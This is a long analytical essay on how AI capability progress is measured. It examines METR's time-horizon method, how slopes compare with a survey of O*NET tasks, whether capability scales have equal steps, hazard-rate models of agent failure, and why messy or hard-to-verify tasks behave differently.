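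The 83% from METR's tasks is not directly comparable to a figure for single ratings, because averaging hides nearly everything besides human time that affects the result. When Mertens and colleagues sort their tasks into about 25 groups by length and average within each group, human time explains 90% of the variation between groups. For single ratings, a comparable measure of fit is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kwa and colleagues averaged over models but not over tasks, so their 83% is more impressive than the 90%. The fairest comparison is between the slopes.

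Slopes also differed between job families. In 11 of the 22, success fell reliably as tasks got longer, by between 0.14 and 0.39 in log-odds per tenfold increase in time. The other 11 showed no clear relationship. Some had too few ratings to tell, such as legal work with 600. But healthcare practitioners had 5,235 ratings, and their slope was close to zero, at −0.06 with a margin of error of about 0.14. The average success rate ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation and repair. That gap is almost three times the effect of making a task ten times longer.

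### What a flat slope does to a horizon

The survey's slope of 0.27 is for a tenfold increase in task length, which is 3.32 doublings, so it equals about 0.08 per doubling, compared with METR's 0.6. If a system succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length, it would succeed on 17% of tasks ten times as long under METR's slope and 53% under the survey's.

For a horizon, the flat slope has a strange consequence. The curve for all 41 models in the survey crosses 50% at about 100 hours of human time. Now suppose the models improve a little, so that the log-odds of success rise by 0.27 at every length. A success rate of 60% becomes 66%, a gain of less than 7 percentage points. But because a tenfold increase in human time costs exactly 0.27, the curve now crosses 50% at about 1,000 hours. A modest improvement has multiplied the horizon by ten. On METR's slope, the same gain would multiply it by less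 than one and a half:

| Data | Slope per tenfold increase | Slope per doubling | Effect of a 0.27 gain on the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, each system on its own | 2.0 | 0.6 | × 1.4 |
| METR's data, reanalysed by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.33 | × 1.8 |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.83 | 0.25 | × 2.1 |
| Survey of O*NET tasks | 0.27 | 0.08 | × 10 |

Under METR's rule, the survey tasks shouldn't be given a time horizon. Personal care and service has the steepest slope of any job family, at only 0.12 per doubling.

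The slope also distorts comparisons of speed. In the survey, the log-odds of success for leading models rose by 0.41 a year. With the survey's flat slope, that gain doubles the feasible task length every 2.7 months, much faster than METR's original seven months. With a slope of 0.6, the same gain would double it about every 18 months. Measured in log-odds, progress was faster on METR's tasks, at about 1.0 a year even on the seven-month trend. Mertens and colleagues recognize the problem and prefer to measure progress by success rates. On tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate of leading models rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

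Doubling times from different kinds of work are therefore comparable only if the slopes are similar. The same condition applies to METR's nine benchmarks, since METR assumed some of their slopes.

### Could the flat slope be a mistake?

The survey's time estimates are rough because people imagined doing the tasks and weren't timed. Random errors like these flatten a slope. If some two-hour tasks are listed as twenty hours and some twenty-hour tasks as two, the long and short groups become more alike. Mertens and colleagues simulated this effect, starting from the slope of 1.08 that they get from METR's data. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5. At that level, half of all estimates are off by more than 5.5 times, such as a two-hour task estimated at more than eleven hours or less than 22 minutes. Some flattening is likely, but probably not this much.

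Nearly all the workers estimated the time a task takes after reading the AI answers, which could have biased their estimates. Someone who has just read five poor answers may decide that the task must take a long time. But that would make long tasks look harder for AI and so make the slope steeper.

Because the outcome is yes or no, random mistakes in the ratings flatten the slope, whereas Mertens and colleagues expect them to weaken the fit without much affecting the slope. If one verdict in five is wrong, a true fall in success from 90% to 30% looks like a fall from 74% to 38%. Still, at the survey's acceptance rate, about a third of the verdicts would have to be wrong to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27. Careless raters don't seem to be the cause either, since the slope was almost identical for workers who passed all four attention checks and for those who failed one.

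A bias that grows with task length would be harder to detect. One five-minute task is to write three restaurant bills, with a half-price starter split between two of them. In a poor answer, both bills included too much for the starter, which anyone can check with a calculator. A one-week task is to design a nine-month programme to train future factory supervisors. A reader can see whether the plan covers everything, but not whether it would produce good supervisors. If flaws are easier to miss in answers to longer tasks, success will seem to fall less with task length than it does. The survey could not test whether this happens.

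Combining many models in one curve can also flatten it, because strong and weak models succeed at different rates on tasks of the same length. This probably explains why Mertens and colleagues get a slope of only 1.08 from METR's data, about half of METR's figure for single models. It doesn't explain why the survey's slope is so low, since the survey's curves for single models were, with few exceptions, no steeper than its combined curve. METR's slope is therefore about four times the survey's when both studies combine their models, and about seven times when neither does. Very short tasks don't explain the difference either, since excluding them lowers the slope in METR's data only from 1.08 to 0.99.

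That leaves the choice of tasks, which I think is the likeliest explanation — or rather, the one that survives these checks best.

The survey's examples are all about 150 words long and had to contain all the information needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words. In real work, finding that information probably takes up much of a long task. An AI system writes roughly as much to answer the one-week example as it does to answer a half-hour example. As with the videos, the human time grows while the number of steps the AI has to get right may hardly change.

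Mertens and colleagues model this by assuming that a task consists of critical steps, each of which depends on the ones before, and that a system fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the last one. They assume the number of steps grows as human time raised to some power γ (gamma). Systems vary in how many steps they get through on a given attempt, and σ (sigma) measures the spread. Under these assumptions, the slope is γ divided by σ. A task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps if γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25. With the same σ, that difference would reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27.

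In Wood's terms, γ is how quickly coordinative complexity grows with human time. A flat slope could also come from a large σ, meaning that success depends on many things besides the number of steps. We can't tell from the slope alone which explanation is right.

The form of the work seems to affect the slope more than its subject does. METR's tasks come mostly from computing and mathematics, yet the survey's slope for jobs in that field is 0.29, barely steeper than the average. The survey's computer tasks include planning a training session for office staff who are switching to a new login system, with no software to run and no automatic check. METR selects tasks that are hard to split up, lets the agent work on real files, and fails it if the result does not meet the required standard. These conditions are likely to produce a steep slope. Both sets of tasks leave out much ordinary work,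 including anything that requires back-and-forth with other people.

### How reliable are the human times?

Even where human time predicts success well, METR's measurements of that time are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a time from successful attempts. In METR's (2026) note on its modelling choices, the author was least sure about noise in the task lengths. Most of the reasonable alternatives in that note lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, but the results generally stay within the published confidence intervals.

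Some of the errors bias the times in opposite directions. The testers are newcomers to the work, so their times are probably longer than experts' would be, as METR acknowledges. But *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks when they weren't getting anywhere, and that METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. If a task takes most people twelve hours, only unusually fast people will finish within eight, and only their times count, so the task will seem shorter than it is.

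In November 2026, ErnestScribbler worked out how much such errors could matter. The original analysis treats each human time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, a small change for intervals that were already very wide. A systematic error would matter more. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 hours or 28.

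The doubling times still moved by less than 10%, since only errors that depend on a task's length can change the trend line's slope. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes with human times estimated by annotators, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. An error of this kind probably explains the difference, because the annotators underestimated the times for the easiest fixes, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth look faster. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, as ErnestScribbler suspects it may have, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

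## Do equal steps on the scale mean equal progress?

Even if METR had timed every task perfectly, its chart would show how fast time horizons grow, which isn't necessarily how fast AI improves. Any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down requires an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal progress.

Suppose the best system scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on some scale in four successive years, so progress looks steady. If we square the scores to get 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, the yearly gain rises from 300 to 700. If we instead count how many times the original score doubles, the yearly gain shrinks from 1 doubling to about 0.4. All three versions rank the systems in the same order, so a researcher who trusts only the ranking can't tell whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

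METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure is a ratio of two slopes on Anthropic's version of the ECI, 1.9 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Such a ratio requires an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal progress, but not a true zero. If a point near the top of the index stands for less capability than a point further down, the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9, and if it stands for more, the speed-up is larger. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it was calculated as if the steps were equal. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending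 on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

### Where the size of a step comes from

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has steps of known size. Interpreting a test score depends on how closely the score tracks what the test measures, and how closely that tracks what people care about. Scores can still give the right ranking when the match is loose in both cases. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. The sizes of differences are meaningful only when both match very closely, as they do for sprinting. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half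 as fast as a professional, because running speed is nearly all that people mean by "fast".

On an ordinary benchmark, how much an improvement raises the score depends on how hard the questions are. If most of them are about equally hard, a small improvement at that level of difficulty raises the score a lot, while a large improvement at other levels barely changes it.

The ECI corrects for the difficulty of each benchmark, but the size of its steps depends on the logistic curve that Epoch AI fits to the scores. On that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the first rise would be about one and a half times the second, because it covers 23 percentage points instead of 15. Both shapes fit the data almost equally well. Lewis cites a comparison from the paper behind the index in which the logistic curve explained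 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line clipped at both ends explained 86.8%.

He considers that choice fairly harmless, because the broad trend looks much the same with either curve. He is more worried that Epoch AI has to assume the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the results show only how the systems rank. Designers build benchmarks to test the systems of their day, and if each new benchmark distinguishes systems over a narrower range of ability, smaller real gains will produce the same jumps in score. The model can correct for this only if the assumed shape is right.

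### Does the exponential belong to people?

The time horizon may not escape these problems, even though minutes have a true zero and a fixed size. Lewis points out that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost in a straight line with the raw score, the share of METR's tasks that a system completes. Each extra 6 percentage points adds about one doubling. The method should produce this pattern when all the systems attempt the same tasks, because the number of successes then contains nearly all the information the statistical model uses to estimate ability. A chart of raw scores would show two roughly straight lines, with the steeper one starting in 2024. The exponential growth appears when METR converts scores into minutes, based on how long people take to do the tasks.

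Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If each step up in difficulty makes a task take a person ten times as long, tasks at three successive levels might take 6 minutes, 1 hour and 10 hours. An AI system that moved up one level a year would then have a horizon that grew tenfold a year, even though its gain in difficulty was the same each year. The exponential growth would come from how human task times increase with difficulty, and any system that improved steadily would show it.

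His evidence is that completion times in psychological studies usually differ by factors rather than fixed amounts, and that differences in ability seem to multiply a person's time. METR's contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same fixes, fit that pattern. Difficulty might also multiply time because a larger task often breaks into several tasks of the next size down. But none of this shows that each tenfold increase in time is an equal step in difficulty. Showing that would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on time.

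If minutes were an interval scale of capability, the consequences would be odd. Lewis compares two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 719. With GPT-2's two seconds from the original METR paper as a starting point, the comparison looks like this:

| Unit | GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of horizon | 293 | 426 |
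| Doublings of horizon | 13.1 | 1.3 |

The update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress when measured in minutes, but only a tenth of the advance since GPT-2 when measured in doublings. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend, both estimates are uncertain, and the same step is much smaller on the 80% horizon, at 40% of everything before it. But any quantity that doubles every six months gains as much in the latest six months as in all the time before.

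The scales also give different results for older models. Measured in minutes, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On an early version of the ECI, the later gap was possibly twice the earlier one, although the data for GPT-3 were sparse. Many people who used the models thought the later gap was smaller.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Lewis's argument leaves open whether the steps are actually unequal. Nguyen and Fithian tested this for METR's tasks, in the limited sense of whether equal multiples of human time mean equal increases in difficulty for AI. Their models have the form

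log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ human time)

where f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allow any smooth curve that never falls and estimate its shape from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. All the systems share one curve and one slope. In a more elaborate version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and tasks from the same family can be unusually hard or easy together.

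The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. To see what this does to the horizon, take some invented difficulties with a similar pattern: 0 for a 3-minute task, 0.5 for a 30-minute task and 2.5 for a 5-hour task, with a slope of 1. Three systems with horizons at those lengths would have these success rates:

| Horizon | Ability | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
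|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0 | 50% | 38% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 2.5 | 92% | 88% | 50% |

Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one covers the same distance on METR's chart as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. But the first step takes only a small gain in ability, since a system that can do half the 3-minute tasks can already do almost as many of the 30-minute ones. The first step multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.6, while the second multiplies them by 7.4. In the real data, Nguyen and Fithian find that systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons differ much less at every task length than the chart suggests.

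A flexible curve will always fit the data it was made from at least as well as a straight line, so they also tested predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Both new models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, which combined four ways of scoring the predictions with three ways of weighting the tasks. Much of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide, so the correction changes estimates of past progress more than estimates of today's horizons.

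METR's tasks therefore fail the last test on the validity checklist, comparability, because equal multiples of human time do not mean the same thing at every point on the scale. There is also no reason the curve should stay straight beyond 30 hours, where the data end. It could flatten again or steepen for longer tasks, and a straight-line model would not show this.

Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result came from plotting each leading system's ability without converting it into minutes. After they stretched and shifted these abilities to fit METR's scale, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published figures, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's figures were closer to the rescaled abilities than to Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons.

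METR's published figures are therefore somewhat inaccurate as horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, but they have roughly equal steps as measures of ability, because a doubling anywhere on the chart multiplies the odds of success on METR's tasks by about the same factor. This is the limited kind of interval scale that a Rasch model provides. Lewis allows that such a scale is possible but objects that the odds of answering test questions are not the same thing as capability, and equal steps in the odds don't resolve that objection.

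### How much the modelling matters

METR's estimates also depend on how it fits the curves, increasingly so as systems approach the end of the task suite. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had made all the curves slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier ones. A research note from METR that month then tried other reasonable choices, concentrating on Opus 4.6 because it was the model closest to the edge of the data:

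| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Allow for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has not made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Strangely, a better record on short tasks would lower a model's 50% horizon. The logistic curve puts success on very easy tasks close to 100%, so it can only fit a few careless failures there by becoming flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, the 50% horizon drops by a quarter and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

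The result for private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The allowance for errors in human times is very rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

These changes have little effect on the long-run trend. At one doubling every 131 days, a 36% cut moves a model back by about 12 weeks. They matter more for claims about the latest few models, because most of the changes lower the newest horizons more than the older ones, which makes recent growth look slower. In Lewis's example, if Opus 4.5 stayed at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 fell to the private-task figure, the step between them would shrink from 426 minutes to 138.

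The note also reports that giving all the models the same slope predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than METR's practice of fitting a slope for each model. This helps the case for equal steps. With a common slope, one system's curve is another's moved sideways, so a doubling of the horizon is the same gain at 50% success, at 80% success and on every task.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

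Epoch AI reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. Around that time, developers were starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and were relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

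The difference between the 90% and 40% speed-ups is a reason for caution. If the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon were both interval scales of the same capability, each would be a linear function of the other, and both would show the same speed-up apart from noise. But there is a lot of noise, especially in the ECI estimates from before 2023.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes the most careful case that the change was real. It fits eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tests how well each curve predicts later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The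 findings held for four ways of choosing which models to include, but this doesn't test the scales, which were the same each time.

Lewis offers another explanation. METR's suite combines two main sets of tasks: single steps that take people under a minute and projects that take up to thirty hours. If the projects separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than the steps do, steady improvement will appear to speed up once systems reach the projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets 95% of single steps right will complete 36% of such projects, and one that gets 97% right will complete 54%. A gain of 2 percentage points on single steps thus produces a gain of 18 points on projects. The difference is smaller in log-odds, which METR's model uses, with a gain of 0.5 on the steps and 0.8 on the projects.

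He thinks something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and their fitted slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. In his words, "You start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". If so, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 because they share a distortion, and neither can confirm the other.

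Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". We would also see steeper slopes if newer benchmarks really are sharper and the model corrects for this properly. Older benchmarks may look less sharp only because most of the models tested on them score near the top. The timing also matches only loosely. METR gives a late-2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 3.6 minutes, already past the join at about one minute, but Epoch AI dates the change in METR's trend to October 2024. A direct test would give each task its own slope and check whether the acceleration remains. METR lists this among the changes it had not yet tried, and Nguyen and Fithian use one slope throughout.

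WeirdML fits both accounts. It is a single benchmark with no join, so Lewis would expect no break in its trend. It also gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break.

The speed-up in mathematics and programming seems more likely to be real than a pure artefact, because developers applied new training methods to these subjects at about the time it started. Its size and shape are much less certain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well, including a steady exponential and one whose growth rate keeps rising.

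### Is time a natural unit after all?

One reply to Lewis is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so an hour of human work is a natural unit even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. If a system can do tasks twice as long, perhaps it can do twice as much valuable work. Lewis takes this reply seriously. On this reading, it isn't absurd for the latest model to add more than all earlier models combined, since a company's sales can grow in the same way.

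But the evidence so far doesn't support a fixed ratio between horizon and value. According to Lewis's summary, METR's studies of software developers went from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speed-up of perhaps 20% while horizons rose from about one hour to five. METR (2026) says that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because even if people have to step in half as often, each failure will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Time also doesn't measure difficulty in general. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to work out information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and asks whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

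A stronger reply is that the trend METR found was not built into its method. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the model that estimates AI systems' horizons does not use their release dates. If systems had stopped improving in 2022, the same method would have given a flat line after that. Lewis agrees that the good fit is an empirical finding. He disputes only how to interpret it, and accepts that the numbers are equally consistent with either interpretation. One reader of his post argued that steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the horizon are the same fact in different units. If so, people who call AI progress steady and people who call it exponential may agree about what has happened so far.

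Another reader pointed out that even temperature has this problem. Physicists could have chosen a scale on which the step from 10 to 100 kelvin equals the step from 100 to 1,000, but they settled on the current scale because it made their theories work. AI researchers have no such theory yet, although a trend that stays straight on METR's logarithmic chart from seconds to hours is at least one reason to measure progress in doublings rather than minutes.

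### Claims that survive

On METR's software tasks, time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a forecaster can extrapolate this trend without deciding how much capability each doubling adds. Each doubling has also brought a roughly similar improvement in the odds of success on those tasks. But there is no support for the claim that a system with twice the horizon is twice as capable, or for an exact percentage by which AI progress as a whole sped up in 2024.

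Some claims about speed don't need an interval scale. Suppose one company took six months to raise its best ECI score from 140 to 150 and another took a year. The first company was faster over that range, even if a point represents different amounts of progress at different places on the scale, because both started and ended at the same scores. Similarly, a researcher can say that one developer is three months behind another if the leader reached the same score three months earlier. METR's figure for Anthropic does need an interval scale, because it compares progress over two different ranges of the index.

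A ranking of models can also be enough for setting limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits could be set using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers could stop at an agreed loss without knowing how much capability a given drop in loss represents. But the ranking must be correct, and loss leaves out everything a model later learns from reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss may differ widely in what they can do.

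## Why do tasks of equal length differ in difficulty for AI?

GPT-5 routinely completed some of METR's two-hour tasks but never completed others. Moss, like Nguyen and Fithian, accounts for such differences by giving each task its own difficulty. A system's success rate on a typical task of a given length then differs from its average success rate across all tasks of that length, and 80% horizons change by about a factor of ten.

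Difficulty for AI must therefore depend heavily on something besides length. Wood's component, coordinative and dynamic complexity are obvious candidates. Psychologists may also have left out other features because those features give people no trouble.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest explanation of why long tasks are harder is that every extra minute is another chance to fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent that hasn't failed yet has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, counted in human time. Like a radioactive element, the agent then has a half-life:

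P(success) = 2^(−human time / half-life)

In Ord's model, an agent's half-life is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. METR's curve with the same horizon and a slope of 0.6 gives 23% for eight-hour tasks. For 32-hour tasks, METR's curve gives 8%, while Ord's gives about one in 65,000.

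Ord's formula nevertheless fitted METR's 2025 data well, with one number per agent instead of two. Taken literally, it treats a task as a chain of equally risky steps in which only the length matters, so two tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard.

Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that later analyses rejected the constant rate. They used curves that allow the chance of failure per minute to rise or fall during a task, and found that it falls. Ord accepted this in 2026, writing that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on". A hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails at a given moment, given that it has not already failed.

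Zhao objects that the data could look like this even if the failure rate never fell within any task. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the rest. It will complete 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. These averages imply a 42% chance of failing in the first hour, but only a 23% chance of failing in the second if it gets through the first. The failure rate seems to fall, even though it is constant on each task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first hour and the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

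A mixture like this can produce any logistic horizon curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, and METR's curves generally meet that condition. Zhao proves that such curves are also compatible with failure rates that rise during a task. The time-horizon chart therefore can't show whether agents get more or less reliable as they work.

Running each task several times provides more evidence about how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a two-hour task is to succeed, because each case involves two hours of work. By the same reasoning, the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. That would mean failure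 rates rise during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

But both conclusions depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task on its own. None of METR's tasks comes in two different lengths, and results recorded only at the end of each task usually can't show that the assumption is wrong.

Zhao found that two small models made more errors on the same arithmetic steps when those steps were part of a longer task. In each task, the model starts from a number, multiplies it by one listed value, adds another, and repeats this with the result. The 48-step version begins with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. The accuracy of the second model, gpt-oss-20b, on the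 first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

Most of Qwen's drop in performance came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. In a later experiment, lengthening the lists alone lowered performance by 11.5 points, while asking for more answers lowered it by 1.3. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop.

When Zhao wrote out every calculation separately, so that no step needed an earlier result, accuracy on the first 24 still fell as more were added. Whether the fall was larger with dependent or independent steps depends on the scale. It was 6 percentage points larger for the dependent chain, but in log-odds it was larger for the independent calculations. This can happen when accuracy starts close to 100%.

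Sheer volume seems to make work harder for these models, which doesn't fit Wood's scheme well because repeating one kind of calculation adds nothing to his component index. The effect may be much smaller for leading systems because they can use a calculator or write a short program.

### Lengthening more realistic tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, did something similar with the kinds of task people actually give agents. They measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if a real agent takes more actions. They also count nested sub-goals and decision points. An instruction to do B if A holds and C otherwise, then merge the results, scores three, while a plain sequence scores one.

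For operating-system and database tasks, the researchers inserted steps that no agent could skip, such as one or two permission checks or two or three filters. For web tasks and simulated robot tasks, they joined several independent tasks together. Joining tasks also creates extra work. For example, a robot that has stacked cubes may need to check that it didn't knock a cylinder out of place.

The experiment covered more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Performance fell with length in all four kinds of work, but agents broke down at very different lengths, and Wang and colleagues conclude that no single breaking point applies across domains. A robot agent that moves single blocks reliably may fail completely when a task takes three moves in a row, while web agents can cope with similar numbers of steps. Counting steps therefore has the same weakness as measuring human time,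 because a step for a robot may be much harder than a step on a web page.

They also used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs. As tasks got longer, poor planning and forgotten constraints became the main types of failure.

Neither way of lengthening a task changes only one of Wood's dimensions. Inserting a required step adds both an act and a dependency. Joining independent tasks comes closer to adding acts alone, but the researchers used one method on web pages and the other on databases, so comparing the methods also means comparing two kinds of work.

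A long task also gives an early mistake more time to do damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In their running example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

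This is close to what Wood meant by coordinative complexity, because the harm comes from later acts that rely on an earlier one. But the timing of the first errors isn't good evidence that failure rates fall during a task. If the system could complete only about 2% of such tasks, a constant failure rate would also put the median first error 18% of the way through. Claude also looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, which biases the result towards early errors.

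### Messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR's original paper lists five systematic differences between the two, the first being that METR's tasks are scored automatically.

In that paper, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as whether conditions change while the agent is working and whether it can undo a mistake. Models did much worse on the messier tasks, and worse than task length alone would predict. But they improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. If that pattern holds, messiness lowers a capability curve without slowing its rise.

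The result is hard to translate into complexity theory because a point on the messiness score, like a point in Wood's total, can stand for different things. Changing conditions belong to dynamic complexity, and unclear goals are closer to the ambiguity on Liu and Li's list. Being unable to undo a mistake makes failure more likely, but none of these theories treats it as part of a task's complexity. METR also compared existing tasks rather than two versions of one task that differed in a single feature, and even its messier tasks are much less messy than drawing up a ward rota.

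How testers score the work also matters, since systems did worse when METR judged the results as a whole. METR (2026) reported in March that many code changes that pass the SWE-bench tests would not be merged into the project's main code. Passing the tests and writing code that a project will accept might each take a programmer two hours, but in Wood's terms they are tasks with different products. A time horizon based on passing tests will be too long for someone who needs code that a project will accept.

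### Judgement without quick feedback

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included several judgement tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have still made some progress on evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a design can seemingly pass METR's bar without being useful. If METR had counted only useful designs, it would have measured no progress, so the apparent trend on such tasks depends heavily on where testers set the pass mark. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks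 that are hard to verify.

Scoring an argument is probably a short task. METR's (2026) September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), an argument-scoring benchmark from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it contains 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts on subjects such as decision theory and philosophy. Experts can judge how good an argument is even if they disagree about whether the position it attacks is right. A model's score depends on how closely its ratings correlate with the experts' ratings.

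Reading and rating one argument involves few acts and hardly any coordination, and the task doesn't change along the way. Wood's indexes would all be low, so they don't explain why models do worse than people on this kind of work. However, the human standard is rough. LMCA has 2,140 expert ratings, so more than half of the arguments have only one expert rating.

A likelier explanation is that developers find such judgement hard to train. In reinforcement learning, software can check a program or a calculation, but not a philosophical argument. Anthropic says that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically. The measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress are mostly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and it says the speed-up may not extend to other work.

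How easily software can check a task's result affects an AI system mostly before it attempts the task, by determining what it could practise during training. Two tasks with the same acts, dependencies and human time could differ in difficulty for this reason alone. Task complexity theorists had little reason to consider this, because people do not need an automatic checker in the same way. Campbell's uncertain links between actions and results come closest, but that uncertainty applies while someone is doing the task.

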